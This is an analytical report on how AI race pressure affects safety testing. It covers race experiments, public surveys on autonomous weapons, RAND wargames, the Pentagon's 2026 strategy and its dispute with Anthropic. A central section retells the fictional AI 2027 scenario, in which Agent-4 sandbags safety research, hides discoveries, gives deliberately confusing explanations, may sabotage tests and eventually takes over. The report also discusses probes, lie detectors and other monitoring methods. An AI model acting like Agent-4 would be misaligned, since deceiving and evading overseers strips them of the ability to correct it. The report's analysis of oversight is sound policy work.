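In many race models, including those of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, players cannot respond to an opponent's last move. The experiment grew out of a different family of models, in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population by imitation. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses a version with only two kinds of developer, those who always follow safety precautions and those who never do. If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is very large, everyone is better off being careful once the risk of disaster passes 33%, but carelessness still spreads until the risk reaches about 78%.

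Fernández Domingos and Han added two strategies that copy the opponent's last choice, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Two copiers who start with the same choice repeat it for the whole race. If only one starts with Unsafe, they take turns choosing it, so half of all their choices are Unsafe.

When higher-earning strategies spread quickly, this model predicts that copiers who start with Safe will take over under the 90% cap and Unsafe choices will almost disappear. But the real players chose Unsafe more than half the time. The model fits the data best when earnings only weakly affect which strategies spread and people often switch at random. It is therefore better evidence that copying could keep a race unsafe than that copying explains what these players did.

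### From a player to a government

Like a player who sees the opponent's last move, a government reading an intelligence report has learned something about what its rival has done and must decide how careful to be next. But the players saw directly, and without error, whether their opponent had chosen Unsafe. An intelligence service is more likely to find out about a new data centre than about a skipped safety test, and it may be wrong, as American agencies were about Soviet missiles.

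If governments copied each other, one false report could disrupt testing for a long time. Suppose two governments are both testing their systems carefully, and each copies what it thinks the other did last. One wrongly hears that its rival has stopped testing, so it stops too. The rival notices and stops its own tests. Meanwhile, the first government sees that its rival had still been testing, so it resumes. Although neither government meant to start being careless, they could keep taking turns at dropping their tests.

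The players were more likely to choose Safe after their opponent had, so copying can also spread caution. This gives a careful government another reason to let its rival see its tests.

However, the experiment cannot show whether knowing more about a rival makes a race more or less dangerous, because every player could see the opponent's choices. There was also no group that played without a competitor. Some players might have chosen Unsafe just as often on their own, since it paid more in every round.

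The players were also individuals paid a few pounds for a 20-minute study, and they represented companies, so national loyalty and fear of a foreign power did not affect their choices. The most important difference from the state models is that a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A state behind in an AI race has a reason for restraint that a losing player lacked, because a disaster caused by its own system would harm it too. Role-played crises, in which officials and experts act as governments, are closer to how states decide but produce far fewer decisions to analyse.

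### Surveys about rivals' autonomous weapons

Other researchers have used survey experiments to study how news about foreign countries affects people's willingness to give up human control. They give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers. Several of these studies are about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter found in a 2013 survey that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed autonomous weapons. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) defended a follow-up study in which support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said in a talk that people's moral qualms "go away" when adversaries are already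 developing and deploying the technology. In *How not to measure the public conscience*, Carpenter (2016) objected that all of Horowitz's scenarios favoured the weapons. His experiment could therefore show that support can rise, but not how much it would fall if people received less favourable information.

In a newer experiment with 2,500 Americans, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025, *AI on the Battlefield?*) found that support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when people learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. Since news about allies also had this effect, fear of an enemy may not be the whole explanation. People may also take other countries' interest as a sign that the weapons work or are acceptable. Competition from other countries did not change support for global limits on military AI, so people who wanted their country to keep up did not necessarily stop supporting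 an agreement.

Opinion polls indicate the size of the shift. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report that 39% of Americans in a Gallup poll supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other nations had developed them first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) adds that the poll covered 3,128 adults and that strong support doubled, from 12% to 25%. In an older Brookings survey of internet users, support for developing AI for warfare rose by a similar amount, from 30% to 45%, if adversaries were already doing so. The Gallup poll asked about the foreign weapons in a follow-up question, which may have prompted some people to change their answer. Comparing randomly assigned groups would provide stronger evidence.

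People can also support developing a weapon without supporting its use. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) found that only 21% of respondents wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49% wanted to research but not deploy them. Yet 71% agreed that the United States should research and develop them to understand the technology and defend against enemies who might use it. A rival's programme may therefore convince many people that their country needs to understand these weapons, but not that a machine should decide whom to kill.

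Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a preregistered experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target changed support for autonomous weapons, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. This suggests that publishing test results could affect public support even during a conflict.

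Distrust of a rival is only weakly linked to support for military AI outside of experiments. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia supported military AI more, but the difference in support between complete trust and complete distrust was only about 0.2 to 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Trust in China was not clearly linked to support in any country, including the United States and Taiwan. In all nine countries, the least popular of the six military uses in the survey was a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

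These surveys measure support for weapons that need less human control, not support for less testing. A government could test an autonomous weapon thoroughly before using it, and many Americans seem to want both advanced AI and testing. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems. The question about rules mentioned slower progress but not a rival overtaking the United States, so support for rules might be lower during a scare like the one after Sputnik.

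## The AI 2027 committee vote and role-played AI crises

Each person in the experiment and the surveys decided alone, but in a real crisis a small group of officials and executives would probably decide together whether to stop and test an AI system. The closest evidence on how such a group might behave comes from fiction and role play. The plot of *AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depends on a meeting of such a group.

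### The vote

In the AI 2027 scenario, an American company called OpenBrain depends on a system called Agent-4 for most of its research by September 2027. OpenBrain's staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. The safety team asks the company's leaders to stop using Agent-4 until the team can run more tests, and to have the previous system, Agent-3, design a replacement that people can understand. The leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese project, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

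A whistleblower then leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and Congress issues subpoenas. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of government officials and company leaders, so some of the people who will decide whether to stop Agent-4 are the people who built it. The White House also considers replacing the company's chief executive, but backs off when employees protest.

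The worried researchers tell the committee that the project depends on a system that may be misaligned, and that there is a serious chance of an AI takeover. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would sacrifice the American lead. To slow down and still keep the lead, the government would have to sabotage the Chinese project or negotiate a last-minute treaty, and both options seem extreme. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

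Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings from this point. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and by 2030 its successors have killed nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and people stay in control.

Rivalry had weakened the checks on OpenBrain's systems months before the vote. In May, the government required security clearances for everyone working on the models, to keep secrets from China. OpenBrain sidelined or fired employees who sympathised with AI safety because it feared they would become whistleblowers. It had agreed to let Britain's AI Security Institute see its models before deployment, but it counted only public release as deployment, so the institute never saw the internal ones. By October, only about ten people inside the project had spent at least a year researching how to align systems this advanced.

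### What the checks had shown

The committee did not lack checks. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, several had produced warnings, but each warning had an innocent explanation:

| Check | What it had shown | Why leaders could discount it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random "noise" to copies of Agent-4 | The copies did better at some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been holding back | Unexplained quirks are common in AI work |
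| Probes of its internal signals | Agent-4 often seemed to be thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated tasks | Probes give false alarms, and safety research involves the same topics |
| Tests that tempt it to misbehave | Some warning signs | These tests give false alarms too |
| Experiments on deliberately misaligned models | OpenBrain's methods could not reliably find or remove the fault | They did not show that Agent-4 had the fault |

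Copies of Agent-3, which was much less capable than Agent-4, also reviewed every line of Agent-4's code. Less worried staff found this reassuring and argued that even a misaligned system could do little harm while the company watched it.

These results add up to a strong case only if the checks are unlikely to all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the committee starts with a 20% estimate that Agent-4 is misaligned, and that each of three warnings is twice as likely if Agent-4 is misaligned as if it is not. If the warnings are independent, the odds rise from 1:4 to 8:4, a probability of 67%. If all three are reactions to ordinary safety research, they count as only one warning, and the probability is 33%. Even a 33% probability would justify stopping unless delay would do at least a third as much harm as losing control.

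The company had been asking for something closer to proof. In April, its general attitude was that its methods seemed to work and that critics had to show otherwise. That standard favoured continuing, because continuing required no proof.

In the race ending, OpenBrain changes Agent-4's written principles after the vote and retrains it briefly. The warning signs go away, and the leaders readily conclude that they have dealt with the risk. But training a system until it passes a check can hide a fault without fixing it. To find out whether the fault was gone, the company would have needed a test it had not used in the retraining, preferably one designed by outsiders.

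### From unreadable reasoning to confusing explanations

Seven months before the vote, OpenBrain had given up its best way of checking Agent-4's explanations. Earlier models had to write their intermediate steps as text, but from March 2027 the company let its models pass long lists of numbers back to themselves instead, a method the scenario calls "neuralese". A token (a word or part of a word) chosen from 100,000 possibilities conveys about 16.6 bits of information (log₂ 100,000), while a list of several thousand numbers might carry more than 1,000 times as much.

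This made the models better at long chains of reasoning, but people could no longer read that reasoning. Researchers had to ask the model to translate and summarise it, or try to interpret the numbers themselves with limited tools. They were also falling behind on checking results, and by April they needed several days to double-check one day of Agent-3's work. By September, Agent-3 could not read Agent-4's reasoning either.

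After the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 pretends that its research is beyond human understanding and gives needlessly confusing explanations when staff ask about it. Some of the work is too complicated for them, so a confusing answer does not prove deceit. The safety team grows more suspicious and sends urgent memos, which the company ignores.

OpenBrain could have refused to build on any result that nobody but Agent-4 could explain. This rule would not have required proof of deception, but it would have slowed the project, and the committee had just voted against slowing down.

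In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but cuts the copies off from their shared memory, so they have to communicate through English messages that people and weaker models can read. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which makes its team of experts five times as large and reduces groupthink.

The researchers take saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each one the same questions about its earlier work. All the versions say that the methods are too complicated for people to understand. But when the questioners, who are experts in the subject, press for details, the versions contradict one another. With the help of a lie detector trained on Agent-4's earlier lies, the team works out that the AI has been hiding discoveries that people could have understood and used. This finally persuades the leaders to shut it down.

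The method is much like questioning witnesses separately, and contradictions were strong evidence of lying. Agreement would have been weak evidence of honesty, because the versions come from the same system and might all have given the same false account. Much of the method's value came from questioners who knew enough to ask good follow-up questions.

The team then builds Safer-1, the slower but more transparent model described earlier. Safer-1 has to reason in English, and the developers avoid training it to make that reasoning look good. Other software rewords the text to disrupt hidden messages, and on large tasks separate copies plan the work, explain it and carry it out. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can see how. They use what they learn from its reasoning to find a better training method, and by January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is both transparent and aligned.

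The improvement ends in February with Safer-3, which is less transparent. Researchers accept it because the overall case for its safety seems good enough. By April, AI systems have written most of the safety case and tests for its superhuman successor. Some staff beg for more time, but the company refuses because DeepCent is close behind. So even in the hopeful ending, six months after the vote to slow down, rivalry leads OpenBrain to rely on explanations that its staff cannot fully check. Unlike in the other ending, AI 2027 makes the system trustworthy.

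### What the committee knew about China

Both endings start from the same estimate that DeepCent is two months behind. They differ in how the committee responds to public pressure and to its members' own fear of misalignment. The scenario therefore shows how intelligence about China could be used as an argument, but not that it decided the vote.

In the race ending, the American lead has grown to three months by November. China now wants both countries to slow down. Its leader realises that American AI could bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have made him afraid of misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions, and most of the American public supports talks. But OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them.

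The fictional leaders consider a two-month lead too short to risk and a three-month lead too valuable to give up. A government that reasons this way will not pause, however large its lead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that moves further ahead uses the extra lead for safety. The fictional leaders behave more like the American officials of 1944 and 1961, who continued their weapons programmes after learning that the rival was weaker than they had feared.

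*Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls this kind of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice", which treats every month of extra speed as worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. The article objects that AI leads do not last, citing the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is a good argument against permanently giving up oversight for a temporary lead. It is weaker against the committee, which believes that a lead of a few months could settle the contest for good because AI is speeding up its own development. A percentage gap also does not show how many months the trailing country needs to catch up.

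More detailed intelligence might have given the committee better reasons to pause. "Two months behind" means that DeepCent is where OpenBrain was two months ago, not necessarily that it will catch up in two months. The arguments put to the committee do not distinguish between how far behind DeepCent is and how fast it is progressing. In August, China had 10% of the world's AI computing power and OpenBrain had 20%, and DeepCent was working at about half OpenBrain's pace. At that pace, it would need about four months to make the progress OpenBrain had made in two.

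The way OpenBrain loses its lead in the slowdown is a reason to ask for that detail. In the scenario, questioning Agent-4 and exposing its lies takes at most a few weeks. OpenBrain loses its lead mainly because it then goes back to a weaker model. DeepCent catches up by December, and OpenBrain does not have a model as good as October's Agent-4 again until January. The committee could have voted only for the investigation and decided whether to replace Agent-4 once it had the results.

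America also had a way to recover from a delay. In August the White House had drawn up plans to give OpenBrain the computing power of other American companies under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. In the slowdown ending, the President carries out this plan, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power to 50%, five times DeepCent's. By February, OpenBrain's AI speeds up research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold. An estimate of how soon America could rebuild its lead would have been as useful to the committee as an estimate of the lead itself.

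Evidence about China's intentions might have mattered too. Before the vote, China had joined European leaders in demanding a pause. American officials could easily dismiss this as a tactic, since a country that is behind gains the most from a pause. If they had known that Chinese leaders were coming to fear their own systems, a treaty might have seemed less far-fetched.

News that DeepCent's system was also unsafe could have pushed the committee toward either pausing or continuing. The case for continuing was that a pause might hand China "control over the future", but China would not gain that control if it could not control its own AI. On the other hand, David Tan's model of the "suicide region" implies that a state that trusts its own system more than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first.

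In the slowdown ending, DeepCent learns about Agent-4's misalignment from a rival's warning and correctly suspects that its own model has the same problem. But it is afraid of falling further behind, so it looks for a quick remedy that barely reduces performance. Hundreds of experts claim to have one. Chinese leaders choose a method that seems good to everyone present, and it fails.

A later attempt at a cross-check fails because of distrust. In June 2028, American diplomats say they can prove that DeepCent's newest model is misaligned if China lets them examine it. China suspects a trick and refuses. The Americans then offer a set of tests for the Chinese to run themselves. The Chinese have older models build and run the tests, and the new model passes. The Americans ask whether it could have sabotaged the tests, since it may have been running security at the data centres, and the talks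 get no further. A result that convinced both sides would have required testers and computers that neither the model nor either country could tamper with.

### Evidence from played games

Role-playing games can produce decisions that no single author planned. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Because the exercises helped shape the story, they are not independent evidence that it is realistic.

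Intelligence Rising is a separate game in which players play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and AI developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They all try to build AI that would transform the world. The game began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and was given firmer rules the next year. Its lead facilitators drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In their experience, races between players were destabilising, cybersecurity was critical, and players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust.

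If a rival can steal a finished model, a country that cuts its tests to get ahead may also be helping that rival advance. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent gets within two months of OpenBrain only after Chinese spies steal an earlier model, Agent-2.

The facilitators drew their lessons from their own memories and judgments of games they had run. An independent party organised the questioning, which may have reduced bias, but the lessons do not measure how often players skipped a safety test after hearing that a rival was close.

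RAND has run more exercises, called "Day After AGI" games. By October 2025 it had played nine crisis scenarios a total of 52 times, for more than 1,400 player-hours, according to Rich Girven. Each game lasted two hours, so the games averaged about 13 players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. The players include policymakers, industry leaders and researchers, so some of them are closer to the real decision than the paid volunteers in the race experiment.

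Some of the games have a setting much like that of the fictional committee. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four games in which players played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president on security, and recommended a response to a crisis.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a different scenario, in which players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had to respond to the development of AGI. Players who believed that AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual processes.

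Those processes give officials from other departments time to question the evidence before the president acts, though they do not test an AI system. The finding therefore supports one step of the story in *AI 2027*, in which believing that being first is decisive leads people to accept less scrutiny. It does not prove that the belief caused the advice, because players who believed in a first-mover advantage may already have preferred aggressive policies.

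A controlled version of these games could test the link. The organisers could give every group the same ambiguous test results, tell half the groups that the rival was two months behind and the rest that it was a year behind, and record how many groups voted to stop. If 30% would stop with a two-month lead and 60% with a one-year lead, about 84 games would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. RAND has already run more games than that.

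### Fiction, players and domestic rivals

*AI 2027* stipulates its most important fact, that Agent-4 is misaligned. If the scenario had made Agent-4 trustworthy, the same vote to continue, based on the same evidence, would have looked like good judgment. The bad outcome in the "race" ending is therefore not evidence that a real committee would be wrong to continue.

AI 2027 is more than an arbitrary plot, however, because Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and several times threw out the whole scenario and began again. They finished the race ending first, then wrote the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. They think slowing down is the better choice, but they do not recommend everything in that ending, and they have since published a separate plan, AI 2040. They also think it very plausible that nobody would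 catch a system like Agent-4. In that case no committee would meet, and the weakness of the checks would matter more than anyone's willingness to act on the results.

A different problem with games is that players lose nothing if they choose badly. They may gamble more freely than officials would, or act more responsibly because colleagues are watching. Two hours is also a short time to weigh technical evidence. Real officials would have staff, secret intelligence and probably several days, though they would also face pressure from voters and companies that a game can only imitate.

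The focus on China may also hide the effect of competition among American companies. In *AI 2027*, the other American companies start three to nine months behind OpenBrain, so by the time of the vote China is the closest competitor. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models close to the most capable. If an American competitor were only a month behind, a company that stopped to test would lose its lead to that competitor before China caught up.

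Domestic competition can also create support for oversight, since companies that are behind may want more checks on the leader. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's American competitors call for immediate regulation in July 2027 to slow it down, but by then the company has too much support from the President for this to succeed.

### The scenario compared with late 2026

The scenario's dates look early. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that when they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they moved their median forecast for a superhuman coder (a system that can do all the coding work of a company's best engineer) a year and a half later.

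Recent measurements also suggest a later date, although progress is very fast. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, when AI systems might complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person years. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. At that rate, it would reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, about 22 months later, in the autumn of 2028. Unreleased models may get there sooner, and the doubling could speed up as AI does more of the research.

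Whether AI research is automated while models still reason in readable English matters more than the exact year it happens. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if the first systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, people will notice misalignment much more easily, and their story would be more optimistic. In late 2026, developers can still read much of their models' reasoning, though it reveals less than it used to. A real committee meeting now would therefore have evidence that OpenBrain had given up seven months before its vote.

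## The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy and its dispute with Anthropic

The fictional committee in *AI 2027* had to weigh the danger of one AI system against the danger of losing a lead. On 9 January 2026, the US military settled the same trade-off for all its AI projects. In a strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told its leaders that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

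The memorandum does not define "imperfect alignment", which could mean that an AI system pursues aims of its own or just that it follows instructions badly. Either way, the sentence generalizes about a comparison that differs from system to system. The strategy covers chatbots for three million staff and AI agents that support decisions up to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to attacking it. A bad meeting summary does far less harm than a badly chosen target, and without tests nobody has a good estimate of how likely either is.

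### What the strategy orders

In a memorandum, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to report every month on how quickly seven flagship projects deploy their systems. Funding for AI projects will depend mainly on usage and on how much the systems help missions. Usage is easy to count, but people may use a system heavily because they trust it too much. The memorandum sets no measure for faults found before deployment. It does require benchmarks for "model objectivity", meant to keep out models whose ideological "tuning" distorts their answers.

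The office must also arrange for the military to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. This could improve safety because a newer model may lack some of the old one's faults. But each new model needs new tests, and a delay as long as the one at UK AISI in 2026 would use up the 30 days before testers finished.

A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The memorandum lists test and evaluation among the areas with "blockers" to remove, and tells staff to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". Hegseth repeated the point on 12 January in a speech at SpaceX's launch site in Texas, saying that barriers to data sharing, "test and evaluation and contracting are now treated as operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

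The memorandum groups testing with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth saw the tests themselves as part of the problem. Read literally, though, barriers to testing could also be obstacles that slow testers down, such as a long wait for a test range. Project leaders who want to skip a test can now ask a board for permission.

The strategy gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services, so that suppliers could not impose their own limits.

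The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a later and more cautious order signed by Donald Trump on 5 June, tells the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster but also to make sure that it is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, which is close to human oversight. The order requires "rigorous" testing, gives agencies 120 days to submit standard test methods for review, and calls for an AI test range if Congress pays for one. When speed and testing conflict, much depends on whether there are enough testers to meet the deadlines.

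### Cuts to the testing office

The clearest measured change in oversight came before the AI strategy, when Hegseth ordered cuts in May 2025 to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently judges whether weapons work before troops receive them. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the cuts had reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight.

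According to GAO, the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. The cut was 59 posts at its largest, not the "nearly 100" reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number of weapon programmes the office oversaw also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, though the staff cuts were only one of several possible reasons. On these figures, the number of programmes per post rose from about three to almost six, then fell to about four.

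Staff told the auditors that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with unrecorded faults. They also worried that the armed services could avoid some tests by using a fast-track route for new weapons. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more fast-track programmes. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110.

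DOT&E's director gave a more positive account in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), writing that the office had continued to ensure adequate testing. CBS News had reported that Robert Behler, who led the office in Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do the job.

The audit measured the capacity to oversee tests, not the number of faulty weapons that got through testing. It covered all weapons, so it does not show how many tests of AI systems the military shortened or dropped. The department may not know the full effect of its cuts either. *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the department lost about 10% of its civilian workforce in 2025, and that GAO found the department had not consistently analysed the consequences.

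### The directive on autonomous weapons

The military's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sets rules for testing and review.

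A department official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That promise is stronger than the directive, which calls for an "appropriate" level of human judgement. This might mean that a person approves a mission but not each target.

The directive also does not cover a language model that suggests targets to a human officer, because such a model is not an autonomous weapon, even if the officer has little time to question it. NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped to organise 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had shared the work equally, each would have had about 29 minutes per attack, including any time spent checking the model's suggestions. A House committee's bill would extend the directive to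 mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

Trump's June order gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week later, concerned that a hurried revision could shorten testing or weaken human judgement. Michael Horowitz, who ran the survey experiment on autonomous weapons described earlier, worked on the directive's 2023 version as a Pentagon official. He told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should require human judgement by law.

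The deadline fell in early September, and by early December there was no public sign of a new directive. Plans for using autonomous weapons have meanwhile moved ahead. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command for drones and other unmanned systems is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. According to the 30 November memo that set this date, the secretary can delegate existing powers to the command if Congress does not pass a law for it.

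Waivers could weaken the directive without revising it. The Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not in statute, so its power might extend to the directive, which is department policy, although the January strategy does not mention the directive. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA, requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver of the directive within 30 days and explain the reason. The number of these waivers would be much better evidence of how the military treats its checks than any speech.

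The same law requires the department to have a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses and a committee of senior officials on advanced AI, according to the legal research group LawAI. A June 2026 Senate bill for the following year would have written some of the directive's testing rules into law, so the board could not waive them.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, it asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, as the January strategy required. When Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards,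 the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

In March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. He also barred military contractors from doing business with the company, and Trump banned its products across the government. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked the two wider bans.

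On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of a bad motive, and that he skipped the notice the law requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s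 Case Next?* that it probably would. There was no sign of a decision by early December, so the September ruling remained in place.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about who should set the limits on a model's use. The Pentagon holds that the law sets them and that responsibility rests with the human operator and the chain of command. It does not want a supplier to have a veto during a war. Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

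Tests could help settle the argument about weapons by showing whether a system works, which neither an "any lawful use" clause nor a supplier's ban can do. Experts trusted by both sides could run Claude through realistic trials to measure how often it chose the wrong target and to look for the sudden shutdowns that Hegseth feared. The objection to surveillance would remain, because even a perfectly accurate surveillance system would violate people's rights.

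The dispute may still affect the checking of AI systems, because a company that has seen a competitor lose government business may be slower to tell the military about its own models' weaknesses, which the developer usually knows best. The department has other suppliers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June order mentions agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks.

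The June order also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. That should help testers, because the system in use will be the version they approved. But if the company later finds a dangerous fault, it will have to wait for permission to fix it.

### The department's case for speed

Hegseth argues that slow procurement endangers troops. *Hegseth Declares War on Pentagon Bureaucracy* (Bluey, 2026) reports that he spoke of "potentially fatal" consequences in the January speech. This can be true. Suppose a system that detects enemy drones would save ten lives a month, and further tests would take three months. The delay would then lead to 30 deaths. If a serious flaw would kill 200 people, the tests are worthwhile only if they have more than a 15% chance of finding it and letting engineers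 fix it. If testers could do the same work in two weeks, the delay would lead to about five deaths and the threshold would fall to 2.5%. Hiring more testers could therefore serve Hegseth's aim better than waiving tests.

The strategy's other argument is that use in the field reveals faults. The plan is to put AI in operators' hands, gather feedback "within days not years" and update the systems quickly. GAO has also recommended testing in repeated rounds with continuing input from users. But it wants testers involved in planning a weapon's purchase as well, so its advice does not support replacing testers with users.

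Field use also reveals only the faults that people notice, sometimes after they have caused harm. Early in the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly hit a girls' school that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS does not establish that an AI system chose the target, but an AI system working from the same data could make the same mistake. A misaligned system that behaved well whenever people were watching would be even harder to catch through field use.

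### Was rivalry the cause?

The January strategy says that military AI "is going to be a race for the foreseeable future", but its public text names no rival country and does not estimate how close any rival is. It says that the United States already leads. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a state that knows it is ahead uses its lead to take more safety precautions. The strategy instead tells the military to build on the lead. Officials may have more detailed intelligence about rivals, but the published strategy does not tie the pace of testing to that intelligence.

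The Pentagon also has motives other than rivalry for loosening oversight. One is dislike of bureaucracy. DefenseScoop quotes Hegseth as wanting to clear away "bureaucratic underbrush". Another is domestic politics. The strategy's section on responsible AI begins with an attack on diversity programmes, and Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Slams Risk-Averse Defense Culture in Starbase Visit* (2026) reports that Hegseth criticised "woke" AI in the January speech.

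Companies that sell AI models also stood to gain from a rule that the military must adopt new commercial models within 30 days. Hegseth announced in the speech that the military would adopt Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. He was speaking at SpaceX, another Musk company, days after it won a $739 million contract, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract*. The timing does not show that the contract influenced the policy.

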